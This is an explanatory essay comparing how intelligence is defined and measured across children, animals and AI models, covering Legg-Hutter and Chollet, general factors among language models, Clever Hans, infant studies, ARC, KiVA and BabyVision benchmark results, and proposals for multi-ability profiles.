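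Leike and Hutter proved that any computer program, even one that does nothing, can get almost the highest possible score on some reference machine. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed to get the highest score on a given machine, can score close to the lowest possible on a different one.

They also proved that no agent dominates another across all computable environments. If two agents ever act differently, some environment rewards the first one's action and punishes the second's. It is therefore normal that none of the toddler, the crow and the language model dominates the others. When a definition includes every possible environment, the weights on those environments always determine the ranking, and the choice of reference machine sets the weights.

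This result does not make the definition useless. The two-button room is as contrived as giving toolmaking 99.9% of the weight, and Leike and Hutter call the machines in some of their proofs unnatural. Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged that changing the machine could reorder agents, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if everyone used simple machines.

Nobody has found an agreed way to tell which machines are natural. One researcher tried to rate machines by how briefly they could imitate one another, but the calculation has no stable answer. Another proposal is to accept only machines that are easy to translate into some standard one, but someone has to choose the standard. Legg and Hutter showed that intelligence can be defined as one number without mentioning people, but their method produces many such numbers and does not identify the right one.

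### Efficiency at learning new skills

Chess programs and exam results led to a different definition. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects that skill is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine, because developers can buy as much of it as they like with training data or built-in knowledge. Chollet, then a researcher at Google, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it starts with and what it experiences into new skills. In simplified form, each task adds this amount to the score:

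value × skill × difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Value is how much the tester cares about the task. Difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how far a good solution has to go beyond the simplest one that worked in training. Priors are the relevant information the system has at the start, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning.

Suppose a child and a program both reach a skill of 8 at a new game with a value of 1 and a difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.2. If the child needs 0.2 units of experience and the program needs 0.6, the child scores 8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.2) = 10 and the program scores 8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.6) = 5. If the test repeated the practice games, the difficulty would be 0 and both would score 0. A model would also score 0 on an exam of questions it had already seen.

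This formula partly avoids the dispute over whether a model's training corresponds to a child's schooling or to evolution. Both go in the denominator, so useful knowledge a child inherits lowers the child's score just as training data lowers the model's. Nobody can calculate the amounts exactly, because Chollet, like Legg and Hutter, defines them by the lengths of shortest programs.

Chollet gives up on a universal scale and argues that human minds are general only in the limited way that physical fitness is. People who run fast also tend to swim well and do more sit-ups, so a set of fitness tests would produce a general factor, but even the fittest person could not survive on the surface of Venus. Similarly, people can find nearly the shortest route through a small number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule.

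A tester must say which tasks count and how much, and Chollet calls the value of one range of tasks over another "entirely subjective". To compare people with machines, Chollet recommends tests that use tasks that matter to humans and assume only the core knowledge infants seem to have. Chollet designed the ARC puzzles this way.

Chollet's measure still depends on weights, but they are now explicit, which is an improvement. A crow's score would show how efficiently it learns the kinds of things people care about. A tester who gave a high weight to finding buried seeds would get a different score for the same crow, and neither score would be wrong.

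### General factors among language models

A single number works much better within a group of similar systems. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) compared 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, reading, mathematics and specialised knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of .73, compared with about .45 to .50 for people. One general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation, compared with 40% to 50% in human samples.

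Part of the difference comes from the tests. Half of them had 300 questions or more, and long tests contain less random error. When Ilić and Gignac used only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to .63, which is still higher than in people. None of the 12 tests measured spatial ability, and three tests of different areas of knowledge correlated with one another at .98 or more, so they were almost the same test. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the factor reflects intelligence or only achievement.

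Other analyses have also found that a few numbers summarise a model's results well. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) uses principal components, which are weighted averages of test scores chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. Three components captured about 97% of that variation. The first was roughly an average of all the scores, the second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mostly reflected programming.

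In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute collected results for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, with many gaps. For the 19 models that had taken the same five, the first component explained 90% of the variation. Some of that was simply progress over time, since later models tend to be better at everything. With the time trend removed, the figure was 77%. Krakauer also divided the models by release date and compared them on four benchmarks:

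| Period | Models | Share explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets the fall after early 2024 as a sign that models were becoming more specialised, with some developers concentrating on step-by-step reasoning. That is possible, but the last figure comes from only four models. Results for four models can have at most three components, so the first component would explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random.

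Krakauer's other evidence for specialisation is that most correlations between benchmarks became negative after the general component was removed, with an average of −.24. Simple arithmetic would produce nearly the same figure. If we subtract each model's average from its five scores, the remainders add up to zero, so they will correlate at about −.25 on average even if they are pure noise. The pattern of the remainders may still be informative. Competition mathematics correlated positively with difficult science questions, and school arithmetic with coding.

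The research group Epoch AI puts the general factor to practical use in its Epoch Capabilities Index, using a method described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Old and new models have rarely been tested on the same benchmarks, so Epoch estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, much as the Woodcock-Johnson tests do for questions and people. This lets researchers compare models that have no test in common. The estimated abilities rose in a straight line over time, although the method does not use dates.

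According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Epoch's index covers coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and agentic tasks, and sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch chose those two figures by convention, like the 0 and 100 that mark the freezing and boiling points of water in Celsius, so they don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. A model that scores 155, however, will probably do better than GPT-5 on most benchmarks of these kinds.

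### Why the factor does not extend to crows and infants

Developers train language models on overlapping text and try to improve them on the same well-known benchmarks, which could make the models' scores rise and fall together. The models also differ greatly in size, and Ilić and Gignac found that a model's number of parameters correlated at .54 with its general score. Mixing large and small models can therefore produce strong correlations, as mixing species C and D did in the earlier example.

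Weak models can have a general factor, as slow-learning animals can. The 591 models averaged only 18% on a set of school mathematics problems. Ilić and Gignac point out that people at all levels of ability show a general factor, so they would define artificial *general* intelligence by the correlations between a system's abilities, not by whether it reaches a human level. Most other researchers use the term for a level of ability, so an announcement that language models have "general intelligence" could mean either that their abilities are correlated or that they have reached a certain level.

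The factor also leaves out whatever every model lacks. If Ilić and Gignac had added a test of bending twigs into hooks, the test on which a New Caledonian crow would do best, all 591 models would have scored zero. Identical scores don't correlate with anything, so the test would have had no effect on the factor.

A tester could still give a crow a score on this scale. Many of the tests offered four possible answers, so a crow pecking at random, or a baby slapping the screen, would get about 25% right. A program could convert that result into an ability score, but the score would be the same as for a model that guessed and would contain no information about the crow or the baby. As with g in animals, a factor found within one group is not evidence about how that group compares with others. The evidence from language models therefore supports using a single number only for language models.

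### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call a mind "familiar" to the extent that it thinks like us, and "strange" to the extent that it does not. A mind can be familiar outwardly, if it behaves as we do, or inwardly, if it also works in the same way. Both kinds of familiarity come in degrees and depend on who "we" are. Dogs are more familiar to most people than octopuses, and an office worker may find a hunter-gatherer's way of thinking less familiar than a neighbour's. They expect AI to be the strangest intelligence people have met, because it shares no evolutionary history or bodily needs with us.

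Language models may be less strange than some writers claim. They learn from human writing, and their conversation is outwardly more familiar than anything an octopus does. Their strangeness shows mainly in which tasks are easy for them.

People often call such uneven ability "jagged", which can hide the fact that the description depends on the standard chosen. A chart that sets the average person's score at 100 for every ability will show people as a flat line and every other mind as jagged. If the chart set the nutcracker's scores at 100 instead, people would look jagged, with a deep dip for remembering where they had buried seeds.

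However, the chart only partly explains AI's unevenness, because a language model's best result predicts its other abilities much less reliably than a person's does.

The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, calls systems with this combination "savant systems". She warns that people could be caught off guard if they expect AI to behave just like a person before it becomes superintelligent. Someone who accepts a single scale of intelligence can agree, because a system could exceed the human total with an unusual mix of abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and deny that such a scale has a well-defined human level or maximum.

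### Is "smarter than humans" meaningless?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, went further in the 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, arguing that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it put thousands of acorns, which is far beyond any person's ability.

Kelly is right that intelligence has many dimensions, but it does not follow that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. If a machine were at least as good as the best person at everything people can do, and better at some of it, it would rank higher however those abilities were weighted. The phrase would then be both clear and true. Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, is close to this. It requires an intellect to greatly exceed human performance "in virtually all domains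 of interest", which does not require a single scale.

The word "virtually" allows a few exceptions, and strict dominance is rare. Even adults do not strictly dominate preschoolers, who were better at spotting an unusual rule. But a few exceptions need not prevent an overall ranking. Suppose an adult is 5 points ahead of a child on each of nine abilities and the child is 2 points ahead on the tenth. The child's weighted total is higher only if the tenth ability gets more than 5/7, or about 71%, of the weight. Hardly anyone would defend giving one ability that much weight in an overall comparison, so it is reasonable to say the adult has more attained ability.

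Calling the AI models of late 2026 smarter or less smart than people was too vague to be useful without a list of abilities, because the exceptions were too large. The models were ahead in much written work and far behind in some kinds of seeing and most kinds of handling objects. The problem lay in those models' uneven abilities rather than in the phrase itself, so later models could change this. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages for as long as human brains and AI systems have different designs. That prediction about engineering could be wrong even if they are right that intelligence has no single scale.

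### Realists and pluralists

In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) trace many disagreements about AI to two views of intelligence that researchers seldom state. Realists believe that there is one universal process of intelligence, that science can discover it, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approach it. Pluralists deny all three claims.

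| | Realists | Pluralists |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Combine many kinds of task into one score | Score each kind of task separately |
| "X is more intelligent than Y" | True or false | A confused comparison |
| Larger models do better on many tests | Progress towards general intelligence | Progress on those tests |
| A model fails at something easy | An engineering problem | A sign that it works in a fundamentally different way |

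Many researchers fall in between. A researcher might believe in a single underlying process but test abilities separately because no good overall test exists. Oldenburg and colleagues list Legg and Hutter's formula and Chollet's ARC puzzles as examples of realism. The formula fits well, but ARC fits less well because the paper that introduced it rejects measuring every intelligence on one absolute scale.

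Pluralists cite the desert ant, which finds its way home by keeping track of how far and in which direction it has walked. This method suits a desert with no landmarks but would be a bad one in a forest, so pluralists conclude that no method is best everywhere. Realists reply that an ant and a person are solving the same problem, how to get home, under different conditions. Pluralists answer that "the same problem" is a description that people have imposed on the ant.

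We can compare two animals without settling that dispute. In the shell game, experimenters could count how often Griffin the parrot and the human adults were right, even if the parrot and the humans tracked the cups in completely different ways. Results like Griffin's are good evidence against strict pluralists, who hold that comparisons between different systems are impossible or meaningless. But they don't support realism, because success on one task does not reveal a universal process.

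Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge another difficulty with pluralism. If intelligence is whatever mental strategy works for a creature in its own surroundings, then nearly every animal alive today is intelligent, because its ancestors survived, and the word no longer distinguishes a crow from a clam. They suggest that pluralists instead rely on properties such as how dangerous a system is to others, how efficient it is in its environment, and how innovative it is compared with others. These properties apply only between particular species or systems, so they do not require a universal scale.

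This answer only partly succeeds. Danger is worth measuring in an AI system, but a virus can be more dangerous than a chimpanzee without learning anything. Innovation is much closer to what people usually mean by intelligence. However, a pluralist who says that crows are more innovative than pigeons is comparing them on a common standard, which strict pluralism does not allow. A milder pluralist, who accepts comparisons of one ability at a time, can use the answer without contradiction.

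On the milder view, "intelligence" also need not cover every useful trait. Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the word only to achieving goals by using information, which excludes thick fur and sharp teeth but not the ant's navigation. A pluralist could also require that the behaviour be able to change with circumstances, which would include a crow that finds a new way to get at food but exclude a moth that keeps flying into a lamp. Flexibility comes in degrees too, but an animal can be flexible about food and rigid about nests, so the extra condition does not bring back a single scale.

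## What happens when children, animals and machines take the same tests?

Comparing a machine with a child on one ability at a time avoids having to decide how much each ability counts, but it requires a test that measures the same ability in both. In 2003 the computer scientists Sanghi and Dowe wrote a small program that did relatively well on many IQ tests. The program could only answer test questions, whereas a person with the same score could almost certainly also hold a conversation and learn a new job.

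### Tasks and interfaces

In *On the universality of cognitive tests*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) separate a task from its interface. The task is the problem the subject has to solve, and the interface is how the subject receives the problem and answers it, such as through speech, pictures, levers or a file of numbers. A universal test would give every subject the same task through an interface suited to that subject.

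One of their examples is Kate Allatt, who had locked-in syndrome. People assumed she was in a vegetative state until someone realised she could spell out words by blinking. Her mind had not changed, but she now had an interface she could use.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo suggest that a fair interface should neither add information about the task nor hide any. If a rat has to explore a maze while a program receives a map of it, they are not doing the same task. But two interfaces can carry the same information and still differ in difficulty. Most adults can multiply 48 by 37 on paper, but few could multiply XLVIII by XXXVII without first converting the numerals.

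In an early trial, people and some simple learning programs did identical exercises through different interfaces, and the people did not clearly win. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concluded that the exercises did not measure intelligence properly, partly because the patterns were too simple and had no social element. They were probably right about those programs, but a researcher who rejects every test that people fail to win will never find out if a machine has overtaken people.

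Many comparisons change the task as well as the interface. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) points out that psychologists usually use picture books to test whether children understand other people's beliefs, while nearly all such tests of language models use only text. The child has to work out from a drawing who can see what, while the model reads it in a sentence. *CheeseBench* (2026) instead gives language models tasks from published experiments with rodents. Like the animals, a model receives no task-specific instructions, only a numerical reward, so it has to discover what the experimenter wants.

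### Clever Hans

Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany, answered questions by tapping a hoof and seemed able to do arithmetic, tell the time and identify the composer of a piece of music. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes how psychologists found out what he was really doing in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*.

Observers first suspected that the trainer was secretly signalling the answers. But Hans could also answer when the trainer was away, and in 1904 an official investigation concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then changed the conditions one at a time. He found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when Hans could not see the questioner's face, which should not affect a horse that can add.

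Pfungst concluded in 1907 that Hans watched people's faces and stopped tapping when he saw tiny signs that he had reached the right number. The questioners did not know they were giving these signs, and Pfungst could not suppress his own even when he tried.

Sending the trainer away earlier had ruled out cheating by the trainer, but not unintended help from everyone else. Hans's impressive ability was reading faces, not doing arithmetic. The skin-cancer program that relied on rulers in the photographs used a similar shortcut.

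### Helpers and hinderers

In the second case, a 2007 study by Kiley Hamlin and colleagues, infants of six and ten months watched a wooden circle with eyes try and fail to climb a hill. In one scene a triangle pushed it up, and in another a square pushed it back down. When the infants could then reach for either shape, 26 of 28 chose the helper, though researchers still dispute the explanation.

Hamlin's team checked whether the infants simply preferred upward movement by showing similar scenes without a living character to help, and the preference disappeared. The team concluded that babies, long before they can talk, judge individuals by how they treat others.

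In 2012 Damian Scarf and colleagues noticed that the climber bounced up and down at the top of the hill after being helped, but did not bounce after being hindered. The infants may have liked the bouncing rather than the helping. Scarf's team made three versions of the scenes, and the two explanations predicted different choices in two of them.

| When the climber bounced | Prediction if infants like helpers | Prediction if infants like bouncing | Infants' choice |
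|---|---|---|---|
| After being helped | Helper | Helper | Helper |
| After being hindered | Helper | Hinderer | Hinderer |
| Both times | Helper | No preference | No preference |

Hamlin replied in 2015 that small differences in Scarf's scenes, such as where the climber's eyes looked, may have kept infants from realising that it wanted to reach the top. When the climber's gaze was fixed uphill, infants again preferred the helper, even without bouncing.

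Then 37 laboratories repeated the experiment together and published the results in 2024. About half of the 567 infants with usable data chose the helper. This is strong evidence against the preference that Hamlin's team first reported, but weaker evidence about what infants understand, because a baby might see that one character helped and the other hindered and still not care which one it picked up.

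### Mitchell's six principles

Mitchell thinks AI research has too few disputes like this one. The psychologist Michael Frank had already compared testing a language model to meeting an alien intelligence. He pointed out that developmental psychologists have long studied another alien intelligence, human children. Mitchell draws six principles from research on children and animals.

| Principle | Example |
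|---|---|
| Be aware of your tendency to see human traits in other things | A monkey that appears to smile is terrified |
| Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and run control experiments | Pfungst hid the questioner's face from Hans |
| Vary the questions | A puzzle about the alphabet uses a new order of letters |
| Find out how the system gets its answers | A model has to state the rule it used |
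| Separate performance from competence | A baby may know that a hidden toy still exists but be unable to organise a search for it |
| Study the errors, and publish negative results | GPT-4 deciphered likely sentences much better than unlikely ones |

The alphabet puzzles led to a dispute much like the one about infants. In 2023 Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people at analogies, including puzzles that ask what *pqrs* becomes if *abc* becomes *abd*. Martha Lewis and Mitchell then changed the order of the alphabet or replaced letters with symbols. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models did much worse. Webb's team replied that the altered puzzles required the models to count positions in an unfamiliar list, which they did badly for reasons unrelated to analogy. When GPT-4 could write and run code to count, it solved the puzzles.

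Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, give examples of tests that failed to detect an ability. In one test of dogs, experimenters put a reward in a container, moved the container out of sight, left the reward there and then showed the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the reward, so researchers concluded that they could not keep track of hidden objects. Researchers later found that the dogs had been following the container, and other tests suggest that dogs can track hidden objects.

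Language models have had a comparable problem with long sums. A model reads text in chunks and may split 1000 into "100" and "0" but treat 999 as one chunk, so the hundreds, tens and units don't line up. Grouping the digits from the right greatly improved the models' arithmetic. As Voudouris and colleagues explain, the models' errors came partly from how they received the numbers.

Success is just as hard to interpret. In *Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations*, Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025) discuss transitive inference, which means working out from "A beats B" and "B beats C" that A beats C. To test a pigeon, an experimenter rewards it for choosing A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, and then offers it B and D together for the first time. A pigeon that chooses B may have worked out the order, or it may have come to associate B more strongly with food during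 training. A language model given a version of the test in words may have learned from many sentences about who is taller than whom. Rane and colleagues warn that it may pass without using the reasoning the task was designed to detect.

### Foraging in a simulated arena

*The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) applies these methods to programs that control a simulated animal looking for food in a three-dimensional arena. The tasks come from experiments on real animals. How the program finds the food matters as much as whether it does. For example, a rat that keeps returning to emptied arms of a maze may eventually find all the food, but it is not showing much spatial memory.

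In 2022 Voudouris and colleagues compared 52 children aged six to ten with 30 programs from a competition held in this environment. Children and programs did about equally well at simple navigation. The children were better at making detours, finding food by elimination and remembering objects that had gone out of sight. Neither group was good at using tools.

The children had years of experience with real objects, while the programs had learned only in simulation. The results therefore compare what they could do when tested and do not show how well the programs could have learned from experience like the children's. In 2024 another team tested language models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, in the same arena without special training, and children still did better. Both models are far behind those of late 2026, so this result is a poor guide to current models.

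### Visual puzzles for children

*KiVA* (Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could apply a change in one picture to another. A participant might see one toy become two. The experimenter asked what had changed (the number), how it had changed (one more), and which of three pictures showed the same change in a different toy. The participants were 42 children aged three to five, who did ten puzzles each, and 250 adults.

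The models could usually say what had changed, and several were better than the children at recognising changes of colour or rotation. They did worse when they had to apply the change to a new object. The best of them, OpenAI's o1, scored lower than the children on number and reflection. Adults made hardly any mistakes.

Small choices in the procedure raised the children's average score. Those who failed a practice puzzle three times did not continue, so the average leaves out children who never understood the instructions. The questions about what had changed also served as hints. Without those questions, another 20 children did worse at choosing the final picture, while adults were just as accurate but slower.

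The children's advantage did not last. *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) reports results on 700 of the puzzles, with three attempts at each stage. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and fairly cheap model from 2025, chose the right final picture 87.0% of the time, against 54.9% for the older GPT-4o. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Gemini answered all three questions correctly on 76.0% of the puzzles.

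A program can also do well on the puzzles without any of a child's other abilities. *A ViT-based Siamese Network for Visual Reasoning in the KiVA-ICCV Challenge* (jsalvasoler, 2025) describes a network built specifically for a contest on these puzzles. The network scored 95.9% and came second. Like the small program that did well on IQ tests, it uses a method that works for little else.

Progress was even faster on another set of puzzles. *BabyVision*, published by Chen, Xie and colleagues in January 2026, collected 388 visual questions that need little language, such as following a line through a tangle, finding two identical shapes or counting stacked blocks.

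| Test-taker | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 16 adults with university degrees | 94.1% | |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, January 2026 | 49.7% | Average of three runs |
| GPT-5.2, January 2026 | 34.4% | Average of three runs |
| Claude Opus 4.5, January 2026 | 14.2% | Average of three runs |
| Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | 90.5% | Could write and run Python code |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 88.9% | Could write and run Python code |
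| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 85.7% | Could write and run Python code |

The July scores come from Kimi (2026), in which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced a new model. Some of Moonshot's staff had helped create the test. With Python, a model can enlarge part of a picture, compare two shapes pixel by pixel or run a route-finding program on a maze. This adds no information to the picture, but it does some of the visual analysis for the model. On ZeroBench, a different set of visual questions, Python raised Claude Fable 5's score from 23% to 46%, so the tools may explain much of the rise on BabyVision too. A person with the same software would probably also do better.

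Chen, Xie and colleagues gave a shorter version with 20 questions to 20 children at each of four ages (three, six, ten and twelve), all from one school. The children had 45 minutes. In January most of the models scored well below the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored above the three-year-olds but about 20 points, or four questions, below the six-year-olds.

These comparisons support a claim about the puzzles, but not the claim that models lacked abilities babies have before they learn to talk. Some of the questions came from textbooks for children under twelve, and some are hard even for adults, who got only 77.8% right when working out how an unfolded cube fits together. Nobody gave the test to babies, and the reported comparisons with children don't show which kinds of question the three-year-olds got right.

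Claude Fable 5 scored 90.5% on BabyVision but solved only 3.5% of the visual problems with tangled loops and separate regions described earlier. Python may account for some of the difference. Developers may also have trained their models on puzzles like those in BabyVision, since its questions are public. Neither score is a good measure of "basic vision" in general.

Whether a model passes a children's test can depend as much on the difficulty of the questions as on their kind. *Children's Intelligence Tests Pose Challenges for MLLMs?* (2026) gives models 12 kinds of task modelled on children's intelligence tests, each at three levels of difficulty. GPT-5, a model from 2025, had perfect scores on five of the tasks at the easiest level. On another task, its score fell from 97% at the easiest level to 11% at the hardest.

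### Learning what causes what

Preschoolers did better than adults at spotting an unusual rule about a machine, and were more willing to believe that it needed two objects at once to switch on. In 2025, Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues gave language models text versions of this kind of problem. The models could choose which objects to put on the machine, and then had to work out which ones switched it on.

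The models usually found the rule when any one of certain objects was enough, but often missed it when two objects had to be present together, even when the evidence was equally good. This pattern held across model families and sizes, and it resembled adults' answers more than children's. Language models learn mostly from text that adults wrote, so they may have picked up adults' assumptions.

The researchers then had the models propose many rules and eliminate those that did not fit. This greatly reduced the bias, which suggests that the models could consider the unusual rule but usually did not without help. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may explore better. Still, the result is a useful exception to the habit of ranking machines by human age, because the adult-like answer was worse in this test.

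### Right answers from unintended rules

Chollet designed the ARC puzzles around the core knowledge that infants seem to have. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow the same rule, such as "keep only what is inside the largest rectangle". The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

Models improved quickly at these puzzles. In late 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on a set of 100, at an estimated cost of nearly $5,000 per puzzle. By then Chollet and colleagues had prepared a harder version, ARC-AGI-2. According to ARC Prize, which runs the contest, the 2025 winner scored about 24% on it under strict computing limits. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which was not bound by those limits, scored 84.6% in February 2026. The organisers have since added a third version, in which players explore small games and work out the rules.

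These scores don't show how a system found its answers. Mitchell's group investigated this with ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles that each involve one basic idea, such as inside and outside. They asked people and three models, o3, Claude and Gemini, to state the rule as well as produce the grid. When the grid was right, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. In the models' other correct answers, the stated rule either did not fit the examples or fitted them in a way the puzzle's designer had not intended.

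In one puzzle, people nearly always noticed that some shapes were horizontal and others vertical, and so did Claude. o3's rule ignored direction and did not fit the examples, but o3 happened to produce the right grid. Gemini looked for patterns in the numbers that stood for the colours and found a rule that fitted the examples, but got the new grid wrong.

Counting only the correct answers where the solver found the intended rule can change who appears to be ahead. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 puzzles and a person solves 70. If the model finds the intended rule in 70% of its correct answers and the person in 90%, the person leads 63 to 56 on this count.

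Gemini's mistake was partly due to the interface. The models received each grid as rows of digits, with 3 for green and 8 for light blue. This code loses no information about the grid, but digits have properties that colours don't, such as numerical size. A person who saw only the digits might also have tried arithmetic.

Several rules can fit a few examples, so an unintended rule is not necessarily a bad one. But a rule about digits, unlike one about direction, will fail if someone changes the code. Asking for the rule is therefore a useful check, though people and models don't always know how they reached an answer. In this study, the stated rules almost always matched the grids that the models produced, whether or not the grids were correct, which makes it more likely that the models had used those rules.

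The same models did badly when they saw the puzzles as pictures, but they sometimes stated the correct rule and then misjudged something like the size of the grid. Counting only correct grids would have overestimated the models on the text version and underestimated them on the pictures.

### Unfairness in both directions

Pfungst guarded against giving Hans too much credit. The philosopher Cameron Buckner worries about the opposite error, which he calls anthropofabulation. This means holding animals and machines to an inflated human standard. For example, critics of research on chimpanzees suggested that a chimpanzee might only follow another's gaze without understanding that the other can see. But people also rely on gaze to judge what someone can see. Buckner takes his remedy from the philosopher David Hume, who held that if people and animals behave in the same way, we should test any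 explanation of the animals' behavior on people too.

The same remedy applies to machines. If a model's errors on a puzzle proved that it had no concept of space, the adults who could not unfold a cube would have no concept of space either. If ConceptARC is evidence that models reach right answers for unintended reasons, it is also evidence that people sometimes do, though less often.

Firestone, who had separated competence from performance in comparisons of people with machines, suggests testing both under more similar conditions. Researchers can give the machine human limits, for instance by blurring its pictures toward the edges as the human eye does, or give people the machine's limits. Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone showed people strange images that had fooled a program and asked them to guess which label the program had chosen. People did better than chance, even though they would never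 have called a patch of static a robin on their own. Some of the apparent difference between people and the program arose because the program had to choose one label from a fixed list.

Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two ways of being unfair to language models. One is to overlook a cause of failure that is unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found in 2024 that several small models gave grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones, which shows some knowledge of grammar, but did badly when asked outright which sentence was grammatical.

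A tester may also dismiss a successful method because people don't use it. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers as on a clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2. The network learned to treat the numbers as rotations and add them using sines and cosines. Children don't add this way, but the method works for any pair of numbers on the clock, so it would be odd to say that the network cannot add them. A tester could reasonably say that of a network that had only memorized the answers it had seen, because it would fail on new pairs.

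### When an excuse can be tested

Sceptics can fairly reply that if a model's every failure can be blamed on the interface, the instructions or the way it reads numbers, no result could ever show that it lacks an ability. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's proposal has the same difficulty. They conclude that a truly universal test would have to try many interfaces and speeds and keep the subject's best result. Further attempts can raise that result but never lower it, so a defender can always ask for another attempt.

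An excuse for a failure should be treated as a hypothesis and its predictions tested. If the container distracted the dogs, they should do better in tests without it, and they did. If the grouping of digits caused the errors in arithmetic, a different grouping should reduce them, and it did. An admirer of Clever Hans could have said that the horse failed only because he was nervous when he couldn't see a face. If so, he should have succeeded when he could see a questioner who didn't know the answer, but he failed then too.

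Sometimes a subject still fails after the most likely obstacle is removed. The chimpanzee Nim never learned grammar, even in sign language, which did not require him to pronounce words. Another obstacle could be to blame, but if the attempt to remove the most likely one was well designed, it is reasonable to conclude for now that the ability is missing. Anyone who disagrees should name the other obstacle and say what would happen without it.

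Explanations that dismiss a success must also be testable. The claim that a success is only pattern matching cannot be tested unless the sceptic says which new question pattern matching should get wrong. Lewis and Mitchell did this when they changed the alphabet, and Webb's team answered with another experiment. A sceptic who called every correct answer a trick and every wrong answer a lack of understanding would be as hard to refute as someone who excused every failure.

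How hard testers should look for a hidden ability depends on the purpose of the test. A hospital choosing software to read X-rays needs to know how often it is right with the hospital's own machines and files. If the software misreads X-rays because of their file format, the hospital can change the format or buy something else, but it should not rely on the software in the meantime. A safety tester has more reason to keep looking, because a model that fails to find a security flaw with one set of instructions may find it with better ones, and an attacker will have time to try them.

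## How would a profile of separate abilities replace the single scale?

Researchers who test children, animals and machines on one ability at a time get many separate results. To turn these into a description of a whole mind, someone has to choose which abilities to list and find a scale for each that means the same thing whoever takes the test.

### A space of possible minds

In a 1984 paper, "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds", Aaron Sloman listed differences between one adult and another, between adults, children and infants, and between humans, chimpanzees, dogs and mice. Machines also differ, even identical computers if they run different programs. Sloman rejected two common ways of organising this variety. One draws a single boundary between things with minds and things without, and the other ranks everything from less mind to more. He wanted researchers to describe how each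 kind of system is built and what its design lets it do.

Many of these differences are in kind rather than degree. For example, some programs can store a goal and return to it after an interruption. Running faster would not give this ability to a program that lacks it.

Sloman later proposed a second map, of the needs a design has to meet. Comparing sonar with a camera, for example, produces a list of trade-offs, and which is better depends on the job. Sonar guides a bat in the dark but is useless for reading a road sign, while a camera can read the sign but needs light.

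Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, surveys attempts to classify minds, starting with Sloman's, and argues that there are infinitely many possible minds. Nobody could describe them one by one, so a classification needs a manageable number of dimensions. Sloman described this task but did not carry it out. Four later proposals, including one by the philosopher Paul Thagard, partly do.

| Proposal | Input | Calculation | Output |
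|---|---|---|---|
| Thagard's checklist | Published evidence about a machine or an animal | None; Thagard judges | A verdict on each of 20 features |
| Universal psychometrics | Results on tests designed for any kind of subject | Ability, from the difficulty of the tasks solved | Scores that do not depend on who else took the test |
| Measurement layouts | Results on varied tasks, with a description of each task | The abilities that best explain the successes and failures | Ability levels with margins of error |
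| ADeLe | Results on written questions, each rated for 18 demands | The level of each demand at which success falls to 50% | 18 ability levels |

### Checklists and universal tests

In *Bots and Beasts* (2021), Thagard assessed machines and animals against a checklist of 20 characteristics of human intelligence, such as problem-solving, learning and creativity. The machines included self-driving cars and the quiz-playing computer Watson, and the animals included bees, octopuses, dogs and chimpanzees. He concluded that all of them fell far short of people.

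A checklist can cover subjects that could never take the same test, such as a bee and a translation program. But two judges may disagree about whether a bee is creative, and the method can't settle the disagreement. People are also bound to do well on a list of human characteristics. Thagard's verdicts on machines predate ChatGPT, so they are of little use for judging current models.

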